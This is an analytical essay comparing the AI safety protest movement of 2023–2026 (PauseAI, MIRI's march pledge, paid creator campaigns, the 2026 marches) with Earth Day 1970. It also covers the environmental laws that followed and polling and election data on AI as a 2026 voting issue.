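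In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but none of the leading labs stopped. A few days later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* magazine that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built a powerful enough AI under present conditions. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

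Ordinary readers alarmed by all this could sign the March letter, but could do little else. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to organise people who wanted to protest. Two people attended the first protest by its British branch, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One was Joseph Miller, who now leads the branch.

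Few insiders joined in. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on a podcast that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". When a newcomer proposed a public awareness campaign on an online AI safety forum in 2023, several people replied that he should consult insiders first, because a clumsy campaign could do harm.

### A bestseller, a statement and paid videos

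By 2025 even Yudkowsky was addressing the general public. That September he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) called the book an instant bestseller and noted praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

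In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry among the first to sign. The 2015 letters had relied on researchers for their authority, but this time the institute also wanted signatories whom people with no interest in AI research would recognise and trust.

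Some campaign groups also began to pay video creators to reach the public. In the previous decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society.

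The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on projects of this kind. Over a year, that is roughly what the national Earth Day office spent, adjusting the 1970 figures for inflation. Dutton or Desser might have approved of the method, but watching an episode is weak evidence of concern. Hank Green's science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI that got 1.8 million views, and Green said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

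### How many people marched

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the peak crowd at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a public discussion afterwards. The march was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

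Three weeks later, on 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind the year before. According to Futurism, he called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, though it was small. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters, and the group's event page lists 189 people as having gone.

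The marchers wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if every other lab did the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would be open to this. Trazzi's group had asked him for such a promise at a protest four months earlier, but nobody has shown that the protest influenced him.

MIRI planned a much bigger march in Washington. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the book's website, people can pledge to march for an international treaty against superintelligence. MIRI will set a date only when 100,000 have pledged, on the grounds that small marches "can send the wrong message". The page's designer explains in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* that a crowd of that size would prove to politicians that the concern was not fringe. In the comments, one reader pointed out that Greta Thunberg began her school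 strike alone at fifteen, and another that protests often grow because people see that the last one went well.

By the end of May 2026 the page had 1,056 pledges. In August MIRI was still asking for more, and there has been no report since of the march taking place. PauseAI's much smaller events did take place, but some drew few people. The event page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* lists seven attendees.

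The biggest increase in support came from an event that no campaign had planned. On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity this decade, according to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). The news was already full of reports about AI agents that had hacked companies. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign, Foot reports. The Santa Barbara oil spill had a similar effect in 1969. Like the conservation groups of that time, PauseAI already existed when worried people wanted a group to join.

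But signing up takes much less effort than marching. About two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). In London, PauseAI marched to Downing Street on 21 November in what it described as its largest rally so far. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout at about 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds. Hundreds joined another London march on 5 December, which Pull the Plug organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

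These crowds are much smaller than the 20 million who took part in Earth Day in 1970, but the 1960s are probably a better comparison. Citizens for Clean Air had more than 20,000 members in New York alone during that decade, before anyone spoke of an environmental movement. PauseAI's British branch had a following of about that size by late 2026.

### Who started it and who spoke

Earth Day and AI outreach both began with a few well-connected people. Nelson was a senator, and the people who first warned about AI were researchers and writers with rich donors. But others took over the work sooner with Earth Day. Within months, local organisers were doing more than Nelson's office, whereas AI campaigners were still recruiting supporters almost one at a time two decades after MIRI's founding.

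Most of Earth Day's speakers were first-time speakers, whereas researchers and celebrities have done most of the talking in AI campaigns. Early AI safety advocates wanted to reach experts, but they would have struggled to find speakers among the general public anyway. People in Los Angeles could see for themselves that the air was dirty, but until ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside the field had any experience of AI that they could have given a speech about.

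Barry Commoner faced a similar difficulty with radioactive fallout, which nobody can see or smell, but his committee involved families in the research by collecting baby teeth. AI campaigners have not yet found an equally good way to involve the public.

Some AI safety advocates want more amateurs to speak publicly about the risk. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk to general audiences, and wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about it in their own communities.

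### Who decided what to ask for

Nelson let every town decide what Earth Day was about. AI campaigners usually ask people to support a demand the organisers have already chosen, such as a treaty or a conditional pause. PauseAI US's organising director told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. The organisers chose this approach because one company that ignores a pause could defeat its purpose, whereas a cleaner river helps even if the next town does nothing about its own. A movement for a pause therefore needs its supporters to ask for roughly the same thing.

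The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s may be a better precedent for this kind of campaign, and *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) urges AI campaigners to copy it. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace activists in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts, and 59 per cent of voters approved it, in places that Ronald Reagan carried. About two years after Forsberg's call, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in support of a freeze.

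She set the demand, but local people decided how to campaign for it, so a movement can have a fixed aim without central control. The superpowers never agreed to the freeze itself.

Pull the Plug is closer to Nelson's model. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how AI develops, and it ended the February march by asking people to discuss their fears in small groups. Their fears differed. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, calls some of the other concerns, such as AI's use of water, "dumb". Rome thinks such arguments made Earth Day's organisers more committed, but they could also break up a coalition. One march in London is too little evidence to tell which is more likely.

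### Existing groups and schools

The environmental movement of 1970 could draw on two decades of local campaigns, and Earth Day spread through organisations with long mailing lists. AI safety had no comparable campaigns or organisations outside its own circle. Much of its early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Advocates could have courted unions and churches sooner, but would have struggled to interest them in a technology that had not yet affected their members.

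By 2026 many of these groups were interested. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, an institute of the AFL-CIO and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A walkout that October had 18 partner groups, among them the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. But adding a logo to a website takes an organisation very little effort. The National Education Association did much more for Earth Day by giving teachers ideas for lessons.

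The two histories differ most in their use of schools. Perhaps half of those who took part in Earth Day were students, and no AI campaign has done anything in schools on that scale. This doesn't seem to have been a deliberate choice, and part of the reason may be that human extinction, unlike picking up litter, is an unsuitable topic for ten-year-olds. But a lesson on what AI is and who should control it would be easy enough to design. Neglecting schools could weaken a campaign's long-term influence, since Hungerman and Moorthy found a lasting effect on attitudes that held up only for people who had been under 20 on Earth Day.

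### The part played by politicians

Members of Congress from both parties led Earth Day, and most of their colleagues gave speeches that day. No elected politician has done for AI safety what Senator Gaylord Nelson did for Earth Day. This was also largely the advocates' own choice, because for years they preferred to brief officials privately.

Politicians have since taken up AI safety one by one. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in February 2026 to talk to Yudkowsky and Soares, Transformer reports. In Britain, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said a week after Coxon's resignation that the government should "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. Neither invited the whole country to take part in anything, as Nelson had with Earth Day.

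### What people could do afterwards

Someone who enjoyed Earth Day could help run a recycling centre, join a lobbying group or take a degree in environmental studies. AI campaigners mostly offer political work. MIRI suggests writing to elected representatives and pledging to march. PauseAI US invited volunteers to *PauseCon US*, four days in Washington in April 2026, to learn how to lobby and meet their congressional offices. Pull The Plug holds local meetings and placard-making evenings.

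Miller told Foot that his demand is easier to meet than the climate movement's because it does not require people to stop using energy. He may be right, but it also gives supporters less to do. Only a few companies can pause the development of the most advanced AI, and supporters have no household task comparable to recycling. This might help the campaign, since Sowards complains that recycling distracted later Earth Days from regulation, but small, regular tasks also keep people involved between marches.

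Most Earth Day committees formed for the event, and some later became permanent groups. In AI campaigning, permanent groups came first. PauseAI was more than three years old when the surge of September 2026 began, so it already had branches and experienced organisers ready for the newcomers. Nobody knows yet how many newcomers will stay.

A few people have already reorganised their lives around the cause, as Denis Hayes did when he left Harvard. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester, put her degree on hold to write about AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI. She helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned, and told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that AI could cause human extinction within two years. The activists Rome interviewed had often kept working on environmental issues for decades.

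## How did public concern become lasting law after 1970?

Earth Day's participants did not agree on any demands, but by the end of 1972 Congress had passed seven major environmental laws, covering air and water pollution, ocean dumping, coasts, marine mammals, pesticides and noise. Earth Day did not start all of this work, some of which was under way before April 1970.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
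| 1 January 1970 | President Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act |
| February 1970 | Nixon sends Congress a clean air bill |
| 4 March 1970 | Senator Edmund Muskie introduces a rival bill |
| 22 April 1970 | Earth Day |
| 10 June 1970 | The House passes a clean air bill, 374–1 |
| September 1970 | The Senate passes Muskie's much stricter version, 73–0 |
| November 1970 | Congressional elections |
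| 2 December 1970 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opens |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act |
| 18 October 1972 | Congress overrides Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act |

The National Environmental Policy Act made federal agencies write an environmental impact statement, a study of the likely damage, before almost any large construction project. Vogel notes in *A Big Agenda* (1987) that few people paid attention to this provision at the time. By the end of the decade, agencies had written about 12,000 statements, and opponents of a project could challenge them in court.

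The idea for the EPA also came from outside the environmental movement. According to Layzer and Rinfret (2019), in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*, it came from a council of mostly business executives that Nixon had appointed to streamline the government. The council's chairman wanted one large department for both natural resources and pollution. Staff members who cared about the environment talked him out of it because they expected mining, logging and other industries to dominate such a department.

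### Nixon and Muskie

In the 1968 presidential campaign neither candidate said much about the environment, and Nixon's staff could not remember anyone asking him about it. But between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who thought air pollution was a serious problem where they lived rose from 28 to 69 per cent. Nixon had won with only 43 per cent of the vote and needed more supporters. He privately considered environmentalism a fad, but thought it could win him votes. His likely opponent in 1972 was Muskie, a Democrat from Maine whom people in Washington called "Mr. Pollution Control".

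Muskie's first bill was modest. He had written the Air Quality Act of 1967, which left most of the work to the states, and he still thought the law needed better enforcement more than it needed replacing. Then in May 1970 a study group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published *Vanishing Air*, a report that called the 1967 law a disaster and Muskie its chief architect. It also accused him of returning to air pollution only when Nixon threatened to take the issue from him. Newspapers covered the report widely.

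Over the summer Muskie had his subcommittee write a far tougher bill. It set national air quality standards based on health alone, whatever they cost to meet, and required a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by 1975. The carmakers objected that they did not have the technology. Muskie answered that people's health required the cut, so the carmakers would have to invent the technology, and the law pushed them to develop the catalytic converter. Vogel calls the contest between Muskie and Nixon a bidding war.

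Earth Day pushed both men to propose stronger laws, since neither would have competed so hard over an issue that voters ignored. But it did not determine what was in the bill. In *The Clean Air Act of 1970* (Rogers, 1990), Paul Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, wrote that Congress chose national standards and deadlines because the 1967 law had failed. Under that law, the government was expected to designate more than 100 air pollution control regions, but there were fewer than three dozen by 1970, and no state had a complete programme. He thought Congress acted so fast because of public pressure after Earth Day. Rogers was defending his own work against the charge that Congress had panicked, and he probably makes the process sound more orderly than it was, given that Muskie changed his mind in a few months. Still, the failure of the 1967 law is well documented.

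The Clean Air Act is a poor precedent for Hoel's advice to leave the plans for later, because Congress already had a failed law to learn from and bills under discussion when the public became alarmed in 1970. Muskie's years of work on pollution had also attracted expert staff, who gave the Senate the advantage when the two chambers negotiated the final text. The result was closer to his version than to the House's.

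Money helped pass the Clean Water Act. Muskie's bill set aside $18 billion for sewage treatment, three times what Nixon had proposed, and governors and mayors lobbied hard for it because it would pay for local building projects. Nixon vetoed it on 17 October 1972. The Senate overrode him by 52 to 12 and the House by 247 to 23, both within about a day.

### The Dirty Dozen

About two weeks after Earth Day, its young organisers bought a newspaper advertisement naming a "Dirty Dozen", 12 members of the House of Representatives they intended to defeat that autumn. Pete McCloskey, the Republican who had co-chaired Earth Day, told KQED that everyone laughed at them. HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017) says the list contained ten Republicans and two Democrats, and that hundreds of students went to the members' districts to turn out voters.

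The organisers chose members of Congress who had bad voting records, were in tight races and came from districts with a major environmental problem that voters cared about, according to Denis Hayes's account in Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again?* (2019). This was a sensible use of a small group of volunteers, who could not have changed the result in a safe seat. Seven of the twelve targets lost, five Republicans and both Democrats on the list.

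The most important of them was George Fallon, a Democrat from Baltimore who had been in the House since 1945. He chaired the Public Works Committee, which gave him influence over building projects in other members' districts, and he was a powerful opponent of mass transit. Fallon lost the Democratic primary to a young challenger named Paul Sarbanes. HuffPost implies that all seven lost in November, but the Biographical Directory of the U.S. Congress records that Fallon failed to win renomination. Hayes thought politicians concluded that "if Fallon was vulnerable, everyone in politics was vulnerable."

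It is hard to say how many of the seven lost because of the campaign. The organisers chose members in close races, so some would have lost anyway, and nobody seems to have compared them with similar members who were not on the list. Grunge's *What Did The Dirty Dozen Mean In 1970?* reports that four of the twelve targets lost in 1972 and eight in 1974. But many Republicans lost their seats in 1974, after Nixon resigned over Watergate, so the higher figure may have little to do with the environment.

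Those involved have also given the campaign too much credit. McCloskey told KQED that Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the other great environmental laws in the four years after the election, and HuffPost writes that a majority of both parties declared themselves environmentalists in January 1971. But both chambers had approved clean air bills before November 1970, with a single vote against, so the defeats could only have affected later votes. When Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act, for example, members of Congress were three weeks from another election, and few wanted to side with him.

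### Research on protest and Congress

To test whether protest moved Congress, the sociologist Jon Agnone compared the number of environmental protests that the *New York Times* reported each year with the number of environmental laws passed. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an early version of his study, which covered 406 laws passed between 1960 and 1994. Each additional protest in a year went with about 2.2 per cent more laws. Other factors mattered more. A bill was 75 per cent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses, and more than 200 per cent more likely in an election year. Public opinion had little effect by itself. Agnone said this was because politicians ignored it until protests drew their attention to it.

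By the time Agnone published the study in 2007, with data up to 1998, the estimate had fallen to 1.2 per cent per protest. Campaigners still gave it a lot of weight. Grist's *Where does our power originate* applied it to climate rallies that Bill McKibben and some college students had organised for $100,000, and concluded that the rallies would raise the chance of federal action by 1.2 to 10 per cent, while more than $150 million a year of lobbying and publicity would have no measurable effect. The estimate is an average over four decades, most of it about other issues, so it cannot support such a precise forecast.

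Agnone gave lobbyists more credit in a later study, *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy 2006). The researchers took 482 environmental events from the *New York Times* between 1961 and 1990 and separated protests from insider activities such as lawsuits and press conferences. The outcomes they examined were the yearly numbers of congressional hearings on the environment and of environmental laws.

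Congress held more hearings when there were more national environmental organisations, and years with many hearings tended to be followed by years with more laws. Protest also seemed to increase hearings, but that result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of hearings the year before. With the same adjustment, neither protest nor insider work alone predicted the number of laws, but high levels of both together predicted more laws. Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, studied the same three decades and also found that protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed, although more conventional activism led to more hearings.

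These results may understate the effect of protest. If a campaign persuades Congress to hold hearings, and the hearings lead to a law, a study that controls for hearings will miss part of the campaign's effect. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) also objects that most such studies ignore the size of protests, so a small picket can count as much as a huge march. The objection is fair, although the fund pays for climate protests and so has an interest in the answer.

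A more basic problem is that Johnson and colleagues tested about ten possible influences with only thirty annual observations. Protests, organisations and laws all multiplied around 1970, which makes it difficult to tell what caused what. Newspapers also rarely report lobbying, so the study probably measured insider work badly, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The finding that protest and insider work succeed together is plausible, and it fits the summer of 1970, when Muskie's staff rewrote a bill after Earth Day. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the rainfall study of Earth Day, in which chance decided which towns had bad weather.

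*Friends or Foes?* (Olzak, Soule, Coddou and colleagues, 2014) found that the environmental movement's strongest allies in Congress were significantly less likely than other sponsors to get their environmental bills passed. Successful sponsors belonged to the majority party and had voting records closer to the middle of Congress. The strongest allies may do worse partly because they propose more ambitious bills, but the finding still suggests that a movement should look for sponsors beyond them.

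### Deadlines, lawsuits and a permanent agency

The 1970s laws had to survive a rapid loss of public interest. Vogel reports that by 1975 only 6 per cent of Americans named ecology among the country's top domestic problems, and only about 100 people came to that year's Earth Day celebration in Manhattan. Meanwhile companies had started to organise. Layzer and Rinfret report that the number with a public affairs office in Washington rose from 100 in 1968 to more than 500 ten years later.

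Congress had partly prepared for regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Ralph Nader and the political scientist Theodore Lowi had popularised the idea, and they blamed vague laws, which let officials make private deals with companies. The Clean Air and Clean Water Acts therefore left the EPA as little choice as possible. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency had at most 90 days to propose national air standards. The states then had nine months to write plans for meeting them, and the EPA had four months to accept or reject each plan. The Clean Water Act contained six deadlines, ending with a ban on all discharges into the country's waterways by 1985.

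Both laws also allowed citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the head of the EPA for failing to do something the law required. The deadlines made these lawsuits much easier to win, because a judge may hesitate to decide whether an agency has tried hard enough but can easily see that it has missed a date.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, founded a month before Earth Day, used this right repeatedly. When the EPA gave 17 states two more years to meet the air standards, the council went to court and had all 17 extensions cancelled. When the agency was late in setting limits on water pollution, the council sued again, and the court forced it to issue limits for more than 30 industries. Lawsuits like these kept pressure on the agency after the mass demonstrations ended. They depended on a few lawyers, paid by members and donors.

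Companies also went to court, bringing more than 150 lawsuits against the water pollution limits. DuPont hired a law firm to sue on the day the EPA published the limits for the chemical industry. Environmentalists and the government together won only about half of the environmental cases that federal courts heard between 1973 and 1980.

Sometimes the deadlines forced the EPA into bad decisions. To meet the standards in Los Angeles, it had to propose petrol rationing, which the mayor called "asinine". In Boston it ordered employers to cut their parking spaces and planned to send notices to 1,500 of them, then found that only 300 were large enough for the rule to apply. The city sued, a judge demanded better evidence, and the EPA eventually dropped its compulsory limits on traffic and parking. By the 1975 deadline it had not given final approval to any state's clean air plan.

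In 1977, when few voters were paying attention, Congress relaxed both laws. Carmakers got until 1980 or 1981 to make emissions cuts originally due in 1975, and the zero-discharge goal lost most of its force. But Congress kept the national standards and citizens' right to sue. The EPA kept growing, and by the end of the decade it was the largest federal regulatory agency, with more than 13,000 employees.

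Peters and Hogwood thought Downs had left unclear whether people learn what they will have to give up for a solution before or after the government acts. With air pollution, they learned afterwards. Los Angeles drivers heard about petrol rationing two years after Nixon had signed the Clean Air Act, when the programme already had an agency to run it and lawyers to defend it. If the argument about cars had come first, the Senate would probably not have voted 73–0 for the bill.

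### Reagan's attempt to weaken the EPA

Ronald Reagan made the most serious early attempt to reverse these policies. He had promised in 1980 not to endanger America's "environmental heritage", but he also campaigned against regulation in general. He chose Anne Gorsuch, a firm critic of environmental rules, to run the EPA, and she cut the agency's staff and budget severely. She also halted enforcement of the Superfund law, which Congress had passed by a large majority in 1980 to clean up toxic waste dumps.

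She did not need Congress to repeal any laws, since a law has little effect if nobody enforces it. But Congress could still investigate how she ran the agency. In December 1982 the House held her in contempt for refusing to hand over documents about Superfund, and in 1983 she and twenty other officials resigned to spare Reagan further embarrassment. He replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first head under Nixon. Congress also intervened when Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, offered oil companies large areas of the seabed. In 1982 it stopped all new lease sales off California.

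Layzer and Rinfret credit environmental groups with publicising attacks of this kind and rallying people against them. Most Americans still wanted clean air and water but had left the matter to the government, so news that it was no longer doing its job could make them pay attention again. It is easier to mobilise people to keep a protection they already have than to win a new one, which is a reason to pass a law early even if it is imperfect.

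The attempted rollback partly succeeded. The laws survived, but the agency lost staff and credibility that took years to recover, and action on acid rain stalled for a decade. The environment also became a more partisan issue over the 1980s. Judged by durable policy influence, which includes enforcement, the early 1980s were a setback for the movement.

### New laws after 1990

In 1990 Congress finally dealt with acid rain by amending the Clean Air Act, and George H. W. Bush signed the amendments. They were the last major changes to the act. After that, environmental groups mostly defended existing laws, often in court. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected industry's argument that the EPA should consider costs when it sets air quality standards. The Court applied the rule that Muskie's subcommittee had written in 1970.

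The biggest exception to the shortage of new laws was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered large tax credits for clean energy. No Republican voted for it. Democrats passed it through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where a determined minority can block most other bills that have fewer than 60 of the 100 votes. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal part of it, without any Democratic votes. They ended the credits for electric cars and set early end dates for the wind and solar credits, but kept others, such as those for nuclear power.

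The Clean Air Act was much better protected than the Inflation Reduction Act. When Reagan took office, Republicans who wanted to weaken it had to attack a law that almost all of their own party had supported and that a Republican president had signed. No Republican in Congress had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. The Clean Air Act also consisted of rules, which Congress cannot normally change through the budget procedure. The two laws worked so differently that comparing them isn't a clean test of bipartisanship, but a campaign that wins with only one party's votes should expect the other party to try to undo its work.

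Broad support in 1970 has not protected everything the EPA later did under the Clean Air Act. The act requires the agency to regulate pollution from vehicles if it finds that the pollution endangers public health. In 2009 the EPA made such an endangerment finding about greenhouse gases, which gave it a legal basis for limiting them. Because the finding was an agency decision, a later administration could try to reverse it without asking Congress. President Trump's EPA did so on 12 February 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

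A coalition that included Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in court on 19 March. About 20 states eventually joined the litigation, along with the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups also sued over how the EPA carried out the repeal. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause in the main case, arguing that the EPA had added a new analysis after public comment had closed. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a hostile account, accuses them of stalling. The case was still pending on 19 November.

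On 14 September the EPA also repealed the 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and promoted the change as saving more than $300 billion. This was more open than George W. Bush's approach in 2004, when environmentalists accused him of using photo opportunities to disguise his record, as Bosso and Guber recount. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that states, cities and environmental groups have challenged the power plant decision too. Alongside the repeal, the EPA proposed removing all its remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act never authorised them. If the courts accept that argument, a future president who wanted to restore the limits would probably need a new law from Congress.

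## Has public concern about AI begun to move elections and laws?

By late 2026 most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but very few called it their most important issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and the AI industry's favoured candidates lost most of their close races. Observers disagree about how much AI affected these results. Three large states had also passed laws on advanced AI by then, two of them before AI had played much part in any election.

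### What Americans agree on

The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, which is close to what AI safety campaigners want. But similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to promote innovation, and people could give both answers without choosing between them.

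The survey began 16 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so people may have been unusually anxious. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that most of the concern predates the resignation. In October 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up only slightly from 60 per cent in December 2025. The parties were fairly close, with 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in favour. Support was lower among independents, at 56 per cent.

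Neither party has a clear public lead on AI yet. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats in September. In the AP-NORC poll, though, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### How few voters put AI first

Estimates of the share of voters for whom AI was a salient issue range from under 1 per cent to 56 per cent, depending on the question. The low figures come from polls that asked voters for their single most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected several from before the election, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported one from the Republican firm Cygnal afterwards. The high figures come from election-day surveys that asked about AI by name,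 which *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared. Most of these questions were about data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on.

| Survey | Question | Share of voters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in their vote, free choice | Under 0.5% (AI or data centres) | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% (AI) | Hashim and colleagues |
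| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in their vote | 3% (data centres) | Lundry |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% (AI) | Mills |
| AP Voter Poll, election day | Issues that were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% (AI data centres) | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll, election day | Issues that were a crucial or major factor | 56% (AI and data centres) | Lundry |

An experiment in the TrueDot survey explains part of the gap. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and would have welcomed a low number, but the random split makes the difference between the halves hard to dismiss.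 People tend to agree that an issue mattered when the question's wording implies it did. In the NBC poll, 90 per cent also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 per cent said the same of the cost of living.

The lower figures look much like the environment's in 2004, but the trend is different. The environment's low ranking had barely changed in decades. AI affected almost nobody's vote in 2024, yet Hashim and colleagues point out that by October 2026 it ranked above crime and gun policy among voters in the battleground states.

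Cygnal found that only 1 per cent of voters said AI had driven their vote, but that voters broadly supported regulating it. When the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after their win, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety political funds called Public First, argues that a small number of voters who care intensely about an issue can swing an election. Guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most Americans, yet both have swung elections. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if 1 per cent of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin would move by two percentage points, which could decide a close race.

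That would not have decided the Senate race in Ohio, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won by about five points after running advertisements that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". But data centres may have mattered more in Ohio than nationally, since the state had 21 local measures about them on the ballot.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters in ten states decided 47 measures on data centres on 3 November, by Lundry's count, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them. (Other counts, which include fewer measures, give 40 of 41.) In Wilmington, Ohio, after the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn the decision. Opposition crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit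 polls in which most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community, although most of them still voted for Republican candidates.

A ballot measure avoids the problem of low salience because it puts the issue to every voter, including people who would never choose a senator because of it. The nuclear freeze campaign also started with local ballot questions. But the votes on data centres were mostly not about AI safety. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, and Lundry thinks the election as a whole was about the cost of living.

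The measures that named data centres averaged 76 per cent for the restrictive side, compared with 64 per cent for those that did not. The five that only set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on any large development, averaged 51 per cent. The towns differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. The results are still a warning for AI safety campaigners, because most AI safety laws also consist of procedures, such as audits and incident reports, which are harder to picture than a large building next to a housing estate.

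### The money on each side

Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, aimed to discourage AI regulation, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave another $25 million. These donors want a single federal law to override the states' AI laws.

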